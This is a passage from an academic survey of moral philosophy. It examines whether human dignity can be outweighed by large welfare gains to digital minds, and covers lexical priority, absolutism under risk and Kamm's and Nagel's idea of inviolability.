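B is enormously worse than A. C differs from B by only a single day in one person's life, yet on the lexical view C is less bad than A. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity*, where a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another. It would also be hypersensitive if uttering one more mild obscenity made a person deserve hell instead of heaven.

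Not every cutoff is hypersensitive. A country may let people vote on their eighteenth birthday and not the day before, but the difference exists because of a law, and legislators could have chosen another age. A defender of dignity can't explain a moral threshold this way, because she doesn't think legislators decide how much slavery counts as grave.

She may reply that the break is vague, and that no particular day marks the threshold, just as no particular grain makes a heap. This removes the arbitrariness of choosing 1,000 over 1,001. But Pummer argues that it only makes the location of the hypersensitivity indeterminate and doesn't make the hypersensitivity itself more plausible. He also doubts the comparison with heaps. When a collection of sand is a borderline heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same thing, and little depends on which one we use. Whether one outcome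 is worse than another seems a more substantial question.

Broome adds that a chain of plausible steps can lead to an implausible conclusion without involving vagueness. In a row of coins, "above the average weight" has a sharp boundary. If each coin is heavier than the next by too little for any scales to detect, nobody can locate that boundary, and it seems that if one coin is above the average weight, so is the next. A threshold for dignity could be like that, which would explain why people can't find it, though not why so much depends on it.

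Another response is to deny that lesser wrongs always count against greater ones. Hart's *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation* develops and defends *relevance views*, on which sufficiently lesser harms are irrelevant to greater ones. A slight would then count against an insult but not against a killing. Many people think about such choices this way, but doing so may make an agent's choices circular. An agent might commit one killing to avoid many enslavements, commit those enslavements to avoid a larger number of imprisonments, and so on down to slights, and then accept all the slights to avoid the killing. A relevance view therefore needs some way to choose when all the options are available at once. It also needs an account of where relevance ends, and Hart acknowledges that it is difficult to say in a principled way when lesser harms should add up.

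The most ambitious response is that violating someone's status differs in kind from causing a loss, so dignity isn't on the scale that runs from killing to slights. Bruns (2021) defends a view that gives people's moral standing priority over the moral significance of what might happen to them. On a view like this, a period of slavery can be shortened without changing the kind of wrong it is, because someone owned for a day is still a slave. The break would come between owning a person and not owning him, which is a better place for it than between 1,000 days and 999.

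But a critic can vary the degree of ownership instead of its duration. In a series of labour contracts, the penalty for leaving could fall gradually from death to the loss of a day's pay. The first worker is effectively a slave, and the last has an ordinary job with a strict employer. A defender must say where in this series the employer stops violating the worker's status. She must also accept that owning someone for one minute is the same kind of violation as owning him for life. If avoiding that kind of violation has lexical priority, an agent may not enslave someone for a minute even to give a trillion minds a good hour. If duration does matter, the critic can restart the argument from shorter and shorter enslavements.

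## When outcomes are uncertain

In the test case, the agent knows exactly what the trade will do, but real agents rarely know that much. Suppose a company can demolish a disused warehouse and build servers that will give a trillion digital minds one good hour each. The warehouse is probably empty, but someone may be asleep inside. If the company knew that someone was there, going ahead would be a grave violation of dignity, and on a lexical view no number of good hours could make up for it. The view's implications are much less clear if the chance that someone is there is one in ten, or one in a hundred million.

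Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolute prohibitions can't cope with such cases. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the objection to every view that ranks one consideration lexically above another. (The Smith of the 2006 paper is Michael Smith. Martin Smith, whose capped scale for headaches appeared earlier, has built a model of lexical priority that is meant to survive the objection.)

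### Too permissive or too cautious

The standard way to handle uncertainty is to multiply the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability and add up the results. The total is the option's *expected value*, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 units counts as a loss of 5.

Maximizing expected value goes wrong if a death counts as infinitely bad. Martin Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the last one. But −∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still −∞, so all three medicines have the same expected value as letting the patient die. By this rule, the doctor may choose any of the four options.

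Smith takes his solution to this problem from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). The solution uses the lexical pairs described earlier and averages each number in the pair separately. If a death counts as (−1, 0), the medicines score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on the first number, and withholding treatment scores −1. The doctor must therefore give the safest medicine.

The pairs also make the agent far too cautious. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone. The drive scores −0.00000001 on the first number. If staying at home carries no such risk, it scores zero, so the agent must stay at home, even if a million friends have headaches. In the warehouse case, the company would have to keep searching the building instead of demolishing it and would never build the servers, because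 each search makes it slightly less likely that someone is inside.

When outcomes were certain, grave violations were counted in whole numbers, so many options tied at zero and welfare could rank them. Under uncertainty, options are compared first by their average number of violations, which can be a fraction, so they rarely tie exactly and welfare rarely affects the ranking. Debreu's obstacle to putting the whole ranking on one ordinary scale also returns, because the chance of a violation varies continuously.

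Huemer gives other examples. If breaking a promise is always wrong and any chance of breaking one is too much, then every action is wrong, because any action might break a forgotten promise. He also considers Parfit's claim that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is worse than losing any amount of lesser goods. Almost anyone has some chance, however small, of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so the claim implies that all charitable money should go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

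If a defender of dignity went to the opposite extreme and gave dignity priority only when a violation is certain, it would almost never have priority, because hardly anything is certain. Even someone who fires a gun at a person's head can say that the gun might have jammed.

### How small risks add up

The natural compromise is a threshold. Above it, no benefit justifies the risk of a violation, and below it, a large enough benefit does. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the company may demolish a warehouse if the chance that someone is inside is 0.9 per cent. But suppose it owns a hundred such warehouses, and the risks are independent. The chance of killing at least one person is then

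1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰,

or about 60 per cent. The company may demolish each warehouse, but it may not demolish all of them.

Smith and Jackson made this point with two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The bystander believes that people may kill an attacker to save the victims but may never kill an innocent person, and doesn't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. If the chance that each skier is innocent is just below the threshold at which shooting becomes wrong, the bystander may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold.

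Some acts are acceptable only separately. A bomb disposal expert might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both, because cutting one wire changes the effect of cutting the other. Each warehouse, by contrast, carries the same risk and brings the same benefit whatever happens to the rest. Huemer argues that if two acts are each right whether or not the agent performs the other, it cannot be wrong to perform both.

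Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against applying the threshold to a whole series of acts, so that demolishing one warehouse would use up part of an allowance of risk. Suppose that courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is one in 100,000, a thousandth of the threshold. After a million convictions they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent, so a threshold for the whole series would rule out any large system of criminal justice. If each person has a separate allowance instead, a juror who once helped to convict a man with a 4 per cent chance of innocence may need stronger evidence in the next trial than a fellow juror who has not.

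Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defended a version of the threshold view in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). One might also apply the threshold to each potential victim, so that nobody faces more than a certain risk of having their rights violated. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians. If the limit is 10 per cent, he may not shoot the man but may fire the missile, because each civilian faces only a 10 per cent risk.

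The same loophole would permit the trade in the test case. An agent who is forbidden to kill a particular person for the sake of *n* digital minds would be allowed to put a thousand names in a hat and kill whoever's name came out, because each of the thousand would run a risk of only 0.1 per cent.

Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a very large but finite weight *d*, then a probability *p* of a violation has weight *pd*, and small risks cause no special difficulty. But with a finite weight, enough good hours could again justify an act that is sure to kill someone.

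### Ignoring the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach tries to keep lexical priority by letting agents ignore extremely small risks. The agent drops every outcome with a probability below a threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then compares the pairs as before. If the threshold is one in 50 million, a drive with a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone counts as perfectly safe, so the agent may fetch the painkillers. But it is still wrong to kill someone to prevent headaches, however many people have them.

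The trouble is that an agent's verdict can then depend on how finely she divides up the outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. Boris's missile would then hit a building with a hundred civilians inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit. If the threshold for ignoring an outcome is 0.3 per cent, Doris may ignore both outcomes and launch, but Boris may not.

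Martin Smith shows that the division can go further. Suppose, to adapt the example, that someone picks a pill at random from a pile of a hundred million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in ten million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular pill, poisoned or not, is one in a hundred million, which is low enough to ignore. If every pill counts as a separate outcome, the agent has to ignore every possible outcome and has nothing left to compare.

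Lee-Stronach avoids this by having agents ignore an outcome only if it is very unlikely compared with the most likely one. If each pill is a separate outcome, all are equally likely and the agent can't ignore any of them. But if "a painkiller" is one outcome and each poisoned pill is another, she may again ignore all the poisoned pills. She always has at least one outcome left to compare, but the result still depends on how she describes the options.

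Barrington also objects that agents who ignore small risks have no reason to prefer a smaller one to a larger one. If a man's two cars both count as perfectly safe, he has no reason to prefer the one that is ten thousand times less likely to kill someone. A company that ignored the chance that someone was in a warehouse would have no reason to spend a minute knocking on the door. Smith's version is less extreme, because he says only that agents *may* ignore such risks, but it still implies that the company would do nothing wrong by not knocking.

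### A limit on the benefits

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that an absolutist can use ordinary expected value. They limit the combined value of all lesser goods, much like the ceiling on welfare discussed earlier. Barrington illustrates this by valuing a killing at −10 million and limiting other benefits to a total of 1,000. Benefits can then justify small risks of killing someone, but never a risk above one in 10,000. If nothing else differs, the safer option is always preferable.

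This approach also handles the warehouse case. In any ordinary expected-value calculation, if each of several acts is best whatever happens with the others, performing all of them is best. But the benefits of the first few demolitions account for much of the available value, so the later ones may no longer be worth the risk.

But existing benefits also count toward the limit. If the total welfare of the world's digital minds were already 999.9 units, further benefits could add at most a tenth of a unit, which would justify at most a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of killing someone. If digital welfare were high enough, the company would again have to keep searching the warehouse.

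Barrington adds a problem for anyone who ranks more than two kinds of consideration. If not killing takes priority over saving lives, and saving lives takes priority over money, then the value of saving lives must have a ceiling too. In Barrington's example, the director of a charity is about to save five million lives and could save one more by driving a car that costs a dollar more to run. The five million lives already bring the total value of lives saved so close to its ceiling that the extra life is worth less than the dollar.

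### Comparing the chances of each result

A threshold can seem arbitrary, because it is unclear why a 28 per cent chance of wrongdoing should rule an option out if a 27 per cent chance does not. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle that is very hard to reject. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though it pays nothing when the first pays, because it has the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

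In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than missing any amount of enjoyment. If there was no promise, watching the game is better than painting. The table shows the chance of doing at least as well as each result, assuming a 50 per cent chance that the promise was made.

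| Result | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
| Watching the game without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is never less likely to do as well, and is sometimes more likely, so it dominates. If the chance of a promise falls to 49 per cent, the third row becomes 49 per cent for painting and 51 per cent for the game, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly one half. (It can be lower if the agent is also unsure how much she would enjoy the game.)

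A threshold of one half is far too high for killing, or for punishing the innocent. Tarsney agrees that it would be implausible for a judge to stop worrying about a sentence because the chance that it is unjust is only 49 per cent. He offers dominance as a minimum requirement that other principles could strengthen. He reports that dominance alone can lower the threshold to nearly zero if agents are uncertain enough about other things that affect the value of their options.

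The result also depends on treating a kept promise as a gain that outranks all others. The lexical pairs have no such gain, since sparing a person counts as (0, 0). The company is certain to get (0, 0) if it leaves the warehouse standing, but has some chance of the better result (0, *n*) if it demolishes it. So in this simple case, leaving the warehouse standing never dominates, even if the chance that someone is inside is 99 per cent.

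### Filtering out the riskiest options

Barrington's own proposal, *filtered maximisation*, has two stages. The agent first gives each option a score for how well it respects her duties, weighted by probability, and discards any option that scores below a threshold. She then chooses the remaining option with the highest overall expected value. Possible violations still count against an option at this stage.

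Suppose a killing counts as −10 million and the threshold is −1,000. A killing that is certain to happen fails at the first stage, so the trade in the test case is wrong at every value of *n*. Demolishing a warehouse when there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone is inside scores −10,000 and also fails. If the chance is one in a million, the demolition scores −10 and passes, and the company may go ahead if the good hours are worth more than 10 units. It should still knock on the door, because making a death less likely has some value and knocking takes almost no effort.

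This gives sensible answers about single acts, but it has strange consequences. Suppose an agent is pointing a gun at a woman named Amber, one of the gun's hundred chambers is loaded, and a 1 per cent risk of killing her would pass the first stage. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to a great many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. With enough lives at stake, the agent ought to pull the trigger. But the agent would have to refuse if she knew the chamber was loaded, and would have no reason to frighten Amber if she knew it was empty. So the agent ought to do something that she knows she would reject if she had all the facts. Barrington thinks any absolutist who tolerates small risks will face cases like this, and sees reasonable arguments on both sides about how much this matters.

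Another consequence, which Barrington finds harder to excuse, is that agents can get around a prohibition by leaving the decision to chance. In the test case, the agent could build a machine that tosses fourteen coins and kills the person only if they all land heads. The chance of this is one in 16,384, so starting the machine passes the first stage, and it is the better option once *n* is more than ten million. If the coins don't all land heads, she can start it again. After about 11,400 attempts, the person is more likely to be dead than alive. A limit on the risk of each act doesn't prevent this, because no single attempt exceeds the limit.

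### Risk as abnormality

Martin Smith thinks these difficulties come from using the same measure of risk to calculate averages and to decide what to ignore. He proposes keeping probability for the first task and using a different measure, *normic* risk, for the second. The more explanation an outcome would need if it happened, the lower its normic risk. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car killed someone on a short trip, people would look for an explanation, such as a brake failure or a child running into the road. If someone picked a poisoned pill at random from a pile, there would be nothing to explain, because that pill was as likely to be picked as any other.

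An agent may therefore ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the pills, even if the chance of death is the same. Smith uses this distinction to answer a common argument against lexical priority, which is that people seem to accept a tiny chance of death for a trivial gain when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Smith replies that crossing the street does not commit them to entering a lottery in which one ticket brings death and all the others win ten dollars.

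Dividing an outcome more finely makes no difference on this account. Suppose someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward and has an 80 per cent chance of infection. The chance of infection in any one second is tiny, but an infection in that second would need no special explanation, so it isn't ignorable. Smith's rule is that "one of these things happened" needs only as much explanation as the most normal of them, so an agent can never ignore every possible outcome. The rule also seems to apply to the names in the hat and the coin-tossing machine, since no result of a random draw or toss needs more explanation than another.

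The drawback is that a random danger can never be ignored, however unlikely it is. If one dose in a billion were contaminated and nobody could tell which, no amount of comfort or pleasure could justify giving someone a dose.

The same rule has a more worrying consequence for large numbers of ordinary risks. Suppose people make a billion drives, each with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone. They will almost certainly kill at least one person, and on average they will kill ten. But a death on any one drive needs as much explanation as a death on any other, so by Smith's rule a death somewhere among the billion is just as abnormal as a death on a single drive. A transport planner could then ignore the risk that anyone will die. Smith admits that his account can let people ignore a likely outcome, and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are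 high, and again points out that nobody has to ignore the risk.

### Incommensurable outcomes in closed boxes

These models all assume that dignity ranks above welfare. Uncertainty causes a different problem if the two are incommensurable. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) presented a puzzle that philosophers now call *opaque sweetening*. Suppose someone has no preference between a seaside holiday and a mountain holiday, and adding a dollar to either would not change this. A fair coin toss determines which holiday voucher goes into which of two closed boxes, and the left box also gets a dollar.

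| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Seaside holiday and $1 | Mountain holiday and $1 |
| Right box | Mountain holiday | Seaside holiday |

One answer is that she should take the left box, since both boxes give her the same chance of each holiday and the left one adds a dollar. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports this answer by arguing that people should use stochastic dominance even when some outcomes aren't comparable. The opposing answer is that she may take either box. However the coin landed, the boxes hold different holidays, and she doesn't prefer either holiday with a dollar to the other without it. So she already knows that she would have no preference if she could see inside. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops the puzzle into the impossibility result that no decision theory for such preferences can meet a handful of plausible conditions.

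The disagreement hardly matters when only a dollar is at stake, but it has serious consequences for the warehouse. Suppose that killing someone for a trillion good hours is incommensurable with sparing him.

| | Someone is inside | Nobody is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish | One person killed, a trillion good hours | Nobody killed, a trillion good hours |
| Leave it standing | Nobody killed, no gain | Nobody killed, no gain |

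Demolishing is better if nobody is inside, and neither option is better if someone is. An agent who compares the options case by case therefore knows that demolishing isn't worse and may be better. This seems a compelling reason to demolish, even if the chance that someone is inside is 99 per cent. Incommensurability was supposed to let the agent refuse, but a small chance that nobody is inside may be enough to remove that permission.

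Stochastic dominance avoids this result. If the agent leaves the warehouse standing, she is certain of an outcome at least as good as "nobody killed, no gain". If she demolishes it, she has only a 1 per cent chance of such an outcome. Demolishing doesn't dominate, so she may refuse. But neither approach requires her to refuse, however likely it is that someone is inside.

### Policies that will almost certainly wrong someone

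Anyone who puts dignity first still has to decide whether permitted risks remain permitted when they add up. Tarsney suggests judging each choice by its own risks and benefits, and treating a combination of permissible choices as permissible. The rifleman may then shoot both skiers, even with one bullet, as long as he could have shot them separately. But if he could only shoot both or neither, he would face a single choice with a risk above the threshold, and would have to let all twenty victims die. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive, but he uses a series of cases to argue that absolutists have no better alternative.

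Suppose that a person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing someone innocent in order to save ten people. Each step below seems permissible if the one before it is:

1. A thousand people each run such a risk, to save different groups of ten.
2. One person runs all thousand risks in the course of her life.
3. She runs them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
4. She presses a master button that does the same thing.
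5. She presses the master button when it is the only one she has.
6. She presses it when the risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. She presses it when she knows their names.

At the end, the agent knowingly kills ten innocent people to save ten thousand. At the first step, the chance that at least one innocent person will die is already about 99.996 per cent. Tarsney thinks the fifth step is the least implausible to reject. Rejecting it means that the agent may press the master button only if she could also have pressed the others.

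The defender might distrust her intuitions about these steps. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, prefers formal rules because people judge risks badly and tend to give small probabilities too much weight. But this doesn't favour the absolutist in particular, because the intuition that the last step is much worse than the first could also be mistaken.

I think the sixth and seventh steps deserve more sympathy than Tarsney gives them.

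Someone who knows whom she will kill can still choose to spare that person, and owes that person a justification if she doesn't. Before the draw, nobody is yet the victim. But this difference can't matter much by itself, because an agent could then avoid the prohibition by deliberately not learning the names.

Rejecting the starting point would be worse. A defender who tolerates no risk can't demolish a building or convict a criminal. Once she tolerates some risk, she has to accept that permissible acts, repeated enough times, will almost certainly violate someone's dignity, and that a government or company can know this in advance. Suppose a company demolishes a hundred million warehouses, each with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that someone is inside, and each demolition gives ten thousand digital minds a good hour. Together the minds gain a trillion good hours, and on average one person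 dies. The defender rejects a trade with these same figures when the company knows who will die.

She could set a limit on the whole programme as well as on each demolition. Whether the company may demolish a warehouse would then depend on how many others it had already demolished, just as the juror's standard of proof depended on earlier trials. Without such a limit, the expected number of victims can keep growing as long as the gains do. Either way, she should give the remaining risk some weight, so that the company still has to knock on every door.

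## Inviolability: dignity as a status and not a quantity

On a lexical ranking, no number of good hours makes it better to kill someone, but preventing two other killings does. Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, describes a killer who has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley towards them. A bystander on a bridge can save the five only by pushing a very large man into the trolley's path, which will kill him. If the number of killings comes first in the ranking, pushing him scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so pushing him is better, although most people think it would be wrong.

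### Violating one person to spare two

Giving dignity more value makes the problem worse, because it strengthens the case for violating one person's dignity to protect that of others. Suppose a critic complains that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of outcomes, fail to respect persons. McNaughton and Rawling (1998) point out in *On Defending Deontology* that a consequentialist can agree that disrespect is terrible and conclude that we should disrespect one person whenever this spares two others the same treatment. They call this move the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner" because it can absorb any value a critic proposes.

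If rights matter because violations are bad, it is hard to see why anyone should have to respect a right when breaking it would mean fewer violations. Robert Nozick first drew attention to this puzzle, which is known as the *paradox of deontology*. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good.

A natural answer is that the bystander would be doing the killing herself. Burri (2014), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, discusses a version of this answer from Thomas Nagel's early work, according to which intending an evil magnifies it from the agent's own point of view. This may explain why nobody is required to push the man, but it doesn't explain why the bystander is forbidden to set her point of view aside and do what is better overall.

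In an interview, Frances Kamm describes someone who has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing somebody else (*Frances Kamm*, Voorhoeve 2009). Killing that person would reduce the number of people the bomber kills, yet Kamm thinks it would still be wrong. If so, the explanation can't be that agents should care most about the killings they themselves commit.

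### A status that depends on what is permissible

Kamm looked at the victims instead. She argued that if people were allowed to kill one person to save five from murder, everyone would be someone whom others may use in this way, including the five and people not involved in the case. If killing the one is wrong, everyone is to that extent *inviolable*. The murderer wrongs the five by killing them, but they are still people whom it is wrong to kill, even to prevent more killings.

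On this account, a person's inviolability consists in what others are permitted to do to them, not in what others actually do. Permitting people to violate someone in order to minimise violations overall would therefore lower everyone's status, even if the occasion to do so never arose.

We can accept a rule against pushing the man without being indifferent to the five. Burri compares a student who hasn't studied for an exam. She must not cheat, even if cheating is the only way to pass, but it doesn't follow that it was fine not to study. Similarly, the rule forbids the only way to save the five, but it doesn't follow that their murder is acceptable.

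Nagel later gave much the same answer as Kamm. In *Personal Rights and Public Space* (Nagel 1995), he treats inviolability as a status that isn't summed across people and doesn't depend on costs and benefits. He thinks that harming someone in certain ways is one evil, and that it would be a separate evil if such harm were permissible.

Kamm thinks the number of people protected matters only when protecting more of them doesn't require violating anyone. If a rescuer can protect either one person or five others from having their rights violated, and doesn't have to mistreat anybody to do so, Kamm says the rescuer should protect the five.

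Kamm suspects people have this status because they are rational beings, but she admits she hasn't yet worked out the underlying conception of a person. Burri uses an argument from Warren Quinn to fill this gap. A person consists of his body and mind, so he should have the main say over what happens to them. If others were allowed to kill him whenever that was best for everyone, his moral status would be that of "a cell in the collective whole".

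### How dignity drops out of the sum

If dignity is a status of this kind, it does not compete with the gains in the test case.

1. To compare two outcomes is to compare what happens in them, such as who lives and how many good hours the digital minds enjoy.
2. A person's inviolability consists in what others may do to her.
3. Killing her does not make it permissible to kill her, and sparing her does not make it any more wrong.
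4. Her inviolability is therefore the same whether or not the trade goes ahead.
5. Whatever is the same in both outcomes cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference in welfare is *n* − *h*, where *h* is the number of good hours the victim loses.
6. The constraint applies to the act and not to this difference. Raising *n* from a billion to a trillion makes the benefit larger, but the act is still one of killing a person to benefit others.

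Suppose the victim would have had another 300,000 good hours. The trade may then make the world better once *n* exceeds 300,000. Someone who believes in inviolability can accept this and still hold that no value of *n* makes the trade permitted or required. By contrast, a lexical ranking by itself rules out only that the trade makes the world better.

A believer in inviolability can keep the ranking of outcomes complete, transitive and Archimedean, and so also does not need persistent parity, infinitesimals or a sharp break between one wrong and the next worst.

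Treating dignity as a status stops *n* from outweighing it, but the sixth step also assumes that *n* does not appear in the rule that defines the status. That rule could be "Nobody may kill her for fewer than a trillion good hours", and she would still keep her status whatever anyone did to her. Kamm herself speaks of constraints with "high thresholds", and Burri thinks that people are highly but not maximally inviolable.

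### The importance of being saved

Shelly Kagan objected in 1991 that inviolability is not the only mark of a person's importance. If others may kill one person to save five, each of us becomes less inviolable but more *saveable*, because others may do more to rescue us. Kamm seems to have no reason to care more about inviolability than saveability.

Burri develops the objection by giving the reason against killing the large man a weight of 10. If the reason to save each person on the track weighs just under 2, the five reasons add up to less than 10, and pushing him is wrong. Adding the two weights gives each person an importance of just under 12. But if the reason to save each person weighs just under 10, pushing him is permissible, and everyone's importance rises to just under 20. On this arithmetic, people are more important under a morality that permits minimising violations than under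 one that forbids it.

Burri doubts the arithmetic because a reason can have different weights against different opposing reasons. Curing a headache is a reason to give someone an aspirin, but curing any number of headaches doesn't seem to justify killing someone. Without fixed weights, we can say only that each rule makes people more important in one way and less important in another. Burri sees no sign that the two effects fail to balance, and concludes that importance favours neither rule.

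Kamm replies that saveability shows someone's status only if we consider her as an individual. We should ask how large a loss we would impose on someone else to save one drowning person, not how many we would kill to save a thousand. A homeowner might give up a valuable jug to keep a great many knick-knacks, but this wouldn't show that each knick-knack has a high status. Voorhoeve answers that we can learn something about the value of each knick-knack from how many it takes to justify giving up the jug. That seems right, though we might learn very little if the number is in the billions.

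The objection is weaker in the test case than in the bridge case, because nobody in the test case needs saving. If the trade were permissible, each mind would gain the status of someone for whose sake others may be killed, provided the killing gives an extra hour to that mind and to enough others. This is a poor substitute for the status of someone who may not be killed for others' benefit.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point with what he calls *unignorability*. The less often others may let a person come to harm, the more unignorable that person is. A morality that permitted violating one person to prevent more violations would make people less inviolable, but it could make up for this by giving them more unignorability or more of some other kind of standing. So the permission need not lower their moral status overall. Kamm could insist that inviolability is the kind of status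 that matters, but Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this begs the question against anyone who doesn't already believe in constraints.

Burri responds by asking which status fits the kind of beings people are, instead of arguing from importance. Rational agents make plans and try to live by their own ideas of what is good, so it is fitting that they have authority over their own bodies and minds. A committed utilitarian can reject this too. But it explains why most people refuse to push the man, and Burri thinks an idea gains some support from the considered judgements it explains. The argument is circular only if it is meant to convince people who don't share those judgements.

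Michael Otsuka has challenged even this version. He suggests that authority over oneself includes the authority to defend it. If the five, or someone acting for them, could use a bystander to fend off the murderer, their rights would be easier to enforce, which might increase everyone's authority overall. Burri answers with a comparison to sovereign states. Since Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century, writers on the law of nations have held that a country under attack may fight its attacker but may not commandeer a neutral neighbour. If it could, no state would have full control of its own territory. Similarly, a right to use bystanders would take away some of the authority it was supposed to protect.

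Burri concedes that people need more than a formal status. A murderer destroys his victims' ability to run their own lives, which is one reason someone may step on a stranger's toes to save five people from being murdered. So the concern for autonomy that supports inviolability also seems to limit it.

### Is it better to be inviolable?

Kamm and Nagel say that people would be worse off without this status, so they seem to treat it as something valuable. Henry Richardson asked why consequentialists can't then include it among the goods they promote. Kamm (2008) replies in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics* that consequentialism is about bringing good states of affairs into existence, whereas inviolability is a status that persons already have.

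This is a good answer to Richardson's question. No agent can produce more inviolability by killing someone or by refusing to, so its value, however great, is the same either way and still cancels out. But value can also be the reason for believing that people are inviolable in the first place. McNaughton and Rawling consider three ways it might be, and reject them all.

On one reading, it is good for people to *believe* in their own inviolability, because this gives them a sense of worth. But then consequentialists can treat the belief as another good to promote, and an agent could sometimes spread it more widely by violating someone. On another reading, inviolability is good in itself, and this is a reason to adopt a morality that includes it. McNaughton and Rawling object that nobody can make people inviolable by adopting a morality, any more than we can abolish a constraint by ignoring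 it. They add that more people might suffer violations under such a morality, because decent agents would have fewer ways to stop the violators. The additional violations could then outweigh the value of inviolability.

Nagel himself holds that people already have rights, and that we can see this because we would all be worse off without them. He admits that this is "a curious type of argument", since the fact that it would be better if something were true does not generally make it true. He thinks the argument may be acceptable when its conclusion is moral and not factual. McNaughton and Rawling disagree. They also doubt that we would be worse off without rights, since nobody's rights are violated in a world where nobody has any.

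The problem of weighing is especially serious for the test case. Suppose we accept inviolability because a morality that includes it is better for everyone. A critic can ask how much better, and compare the answer with the good hours that the digital minds would gain under a morality that allowed the trade. Dignity would then be weighed against welfare again, and with a large enough *n*, the morality that allows the trade would come out better.

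McNaughton and Rawling instead offer no such reason. They follow W. D. Ross, who held that some duties do not rest on the value of outcomes. A person who has made a promise should keep it, even if breaking it would lead other people to keep more of theirs, because she owes this to the person she promised. Once we accept that people can have direct claims of this kind, the form of a claim not to be killed is no longer puzzling. It may be a basic fact about how people are related that each must not torture or kill the others. McNaughton and Rawling acknowledge that this doesn't prove that there are constraints, but every moral theory has to start from unproven assumptions, and consequentialists don't prove that morality is only about increasing value either.

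This is probably the safer position for a defender of dignity. She can say that being inviolable is good, as long as her argument doesn't depend on that claim.

### Can dignity still be a value?

Other philosophers think a status needs a value behind it. Muders (2024), in *Human Dignity as a Value*, argues that a list of rights and duties doesn't explain what the list is for. If someone asks why we must not torment a cat for fun, a natural answer is that cats matter. Muders thinks dignity is the corresponding value of persons, and that the norms protecting people are harder to override because this value is higher.

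Muders then faces the objection about humiliating one person to spare two. He answers that one person's dignity is *incomparable* with another's, so two people's dignity is not worth more than one's. This blocks the argument that the humiliation would be better, but it also implies that humiliating the one is no worse than letting the two suffer. The humiliation must therefore be forbidden on some other ground, and if that ground is a duty owed to each person, the duty plays the role that Kamm assigned to inviolability. The incomparability claim also compares dignity only with dignity, so Muders would need a further claim about dignity and welfare to cover the test case.

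Muders is less strict about large numbers. Marcus Düwell holds that the duties arising from dignity override all other considerations but not one another, so it might be permissible to commit one violation to prevent hundreds. Muders disagrees, and tentatively suggests that someone who kills one person to save hundreds may not violate that person's dignity at all, because the killer need not believe that the victim has no say in his own affairs. On this view dignity never gives way, but the victim still dies, and an agent could use the same reasoning to defend killing someone to give a trillion minds a good hour.

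Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, reads Kant's idea the opposite way and speaks of the *status* of humanity rather than its value. On this reading, to have dignity is to belong to the group over which people must be able to universalise their principles of action. An agent considering the trade would ask whether her principle could hold for everyone in the group, including the victim, rather than how much the victim is worth.

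### When enough is at stake

Few people believe that a constraint should hold whatever the consequences. McNaughton and Rawling note that to reject consequentialism, it is enough to think it wrong to kill an innocent person just to make the world slightly better. Burri thinks most people agree that killing one person to save others becomes permissible once the difference in numbers is large enough. *Threshold deontology* turns this into a general rule that a constraint holds only until the good at stake reaches a certain level.

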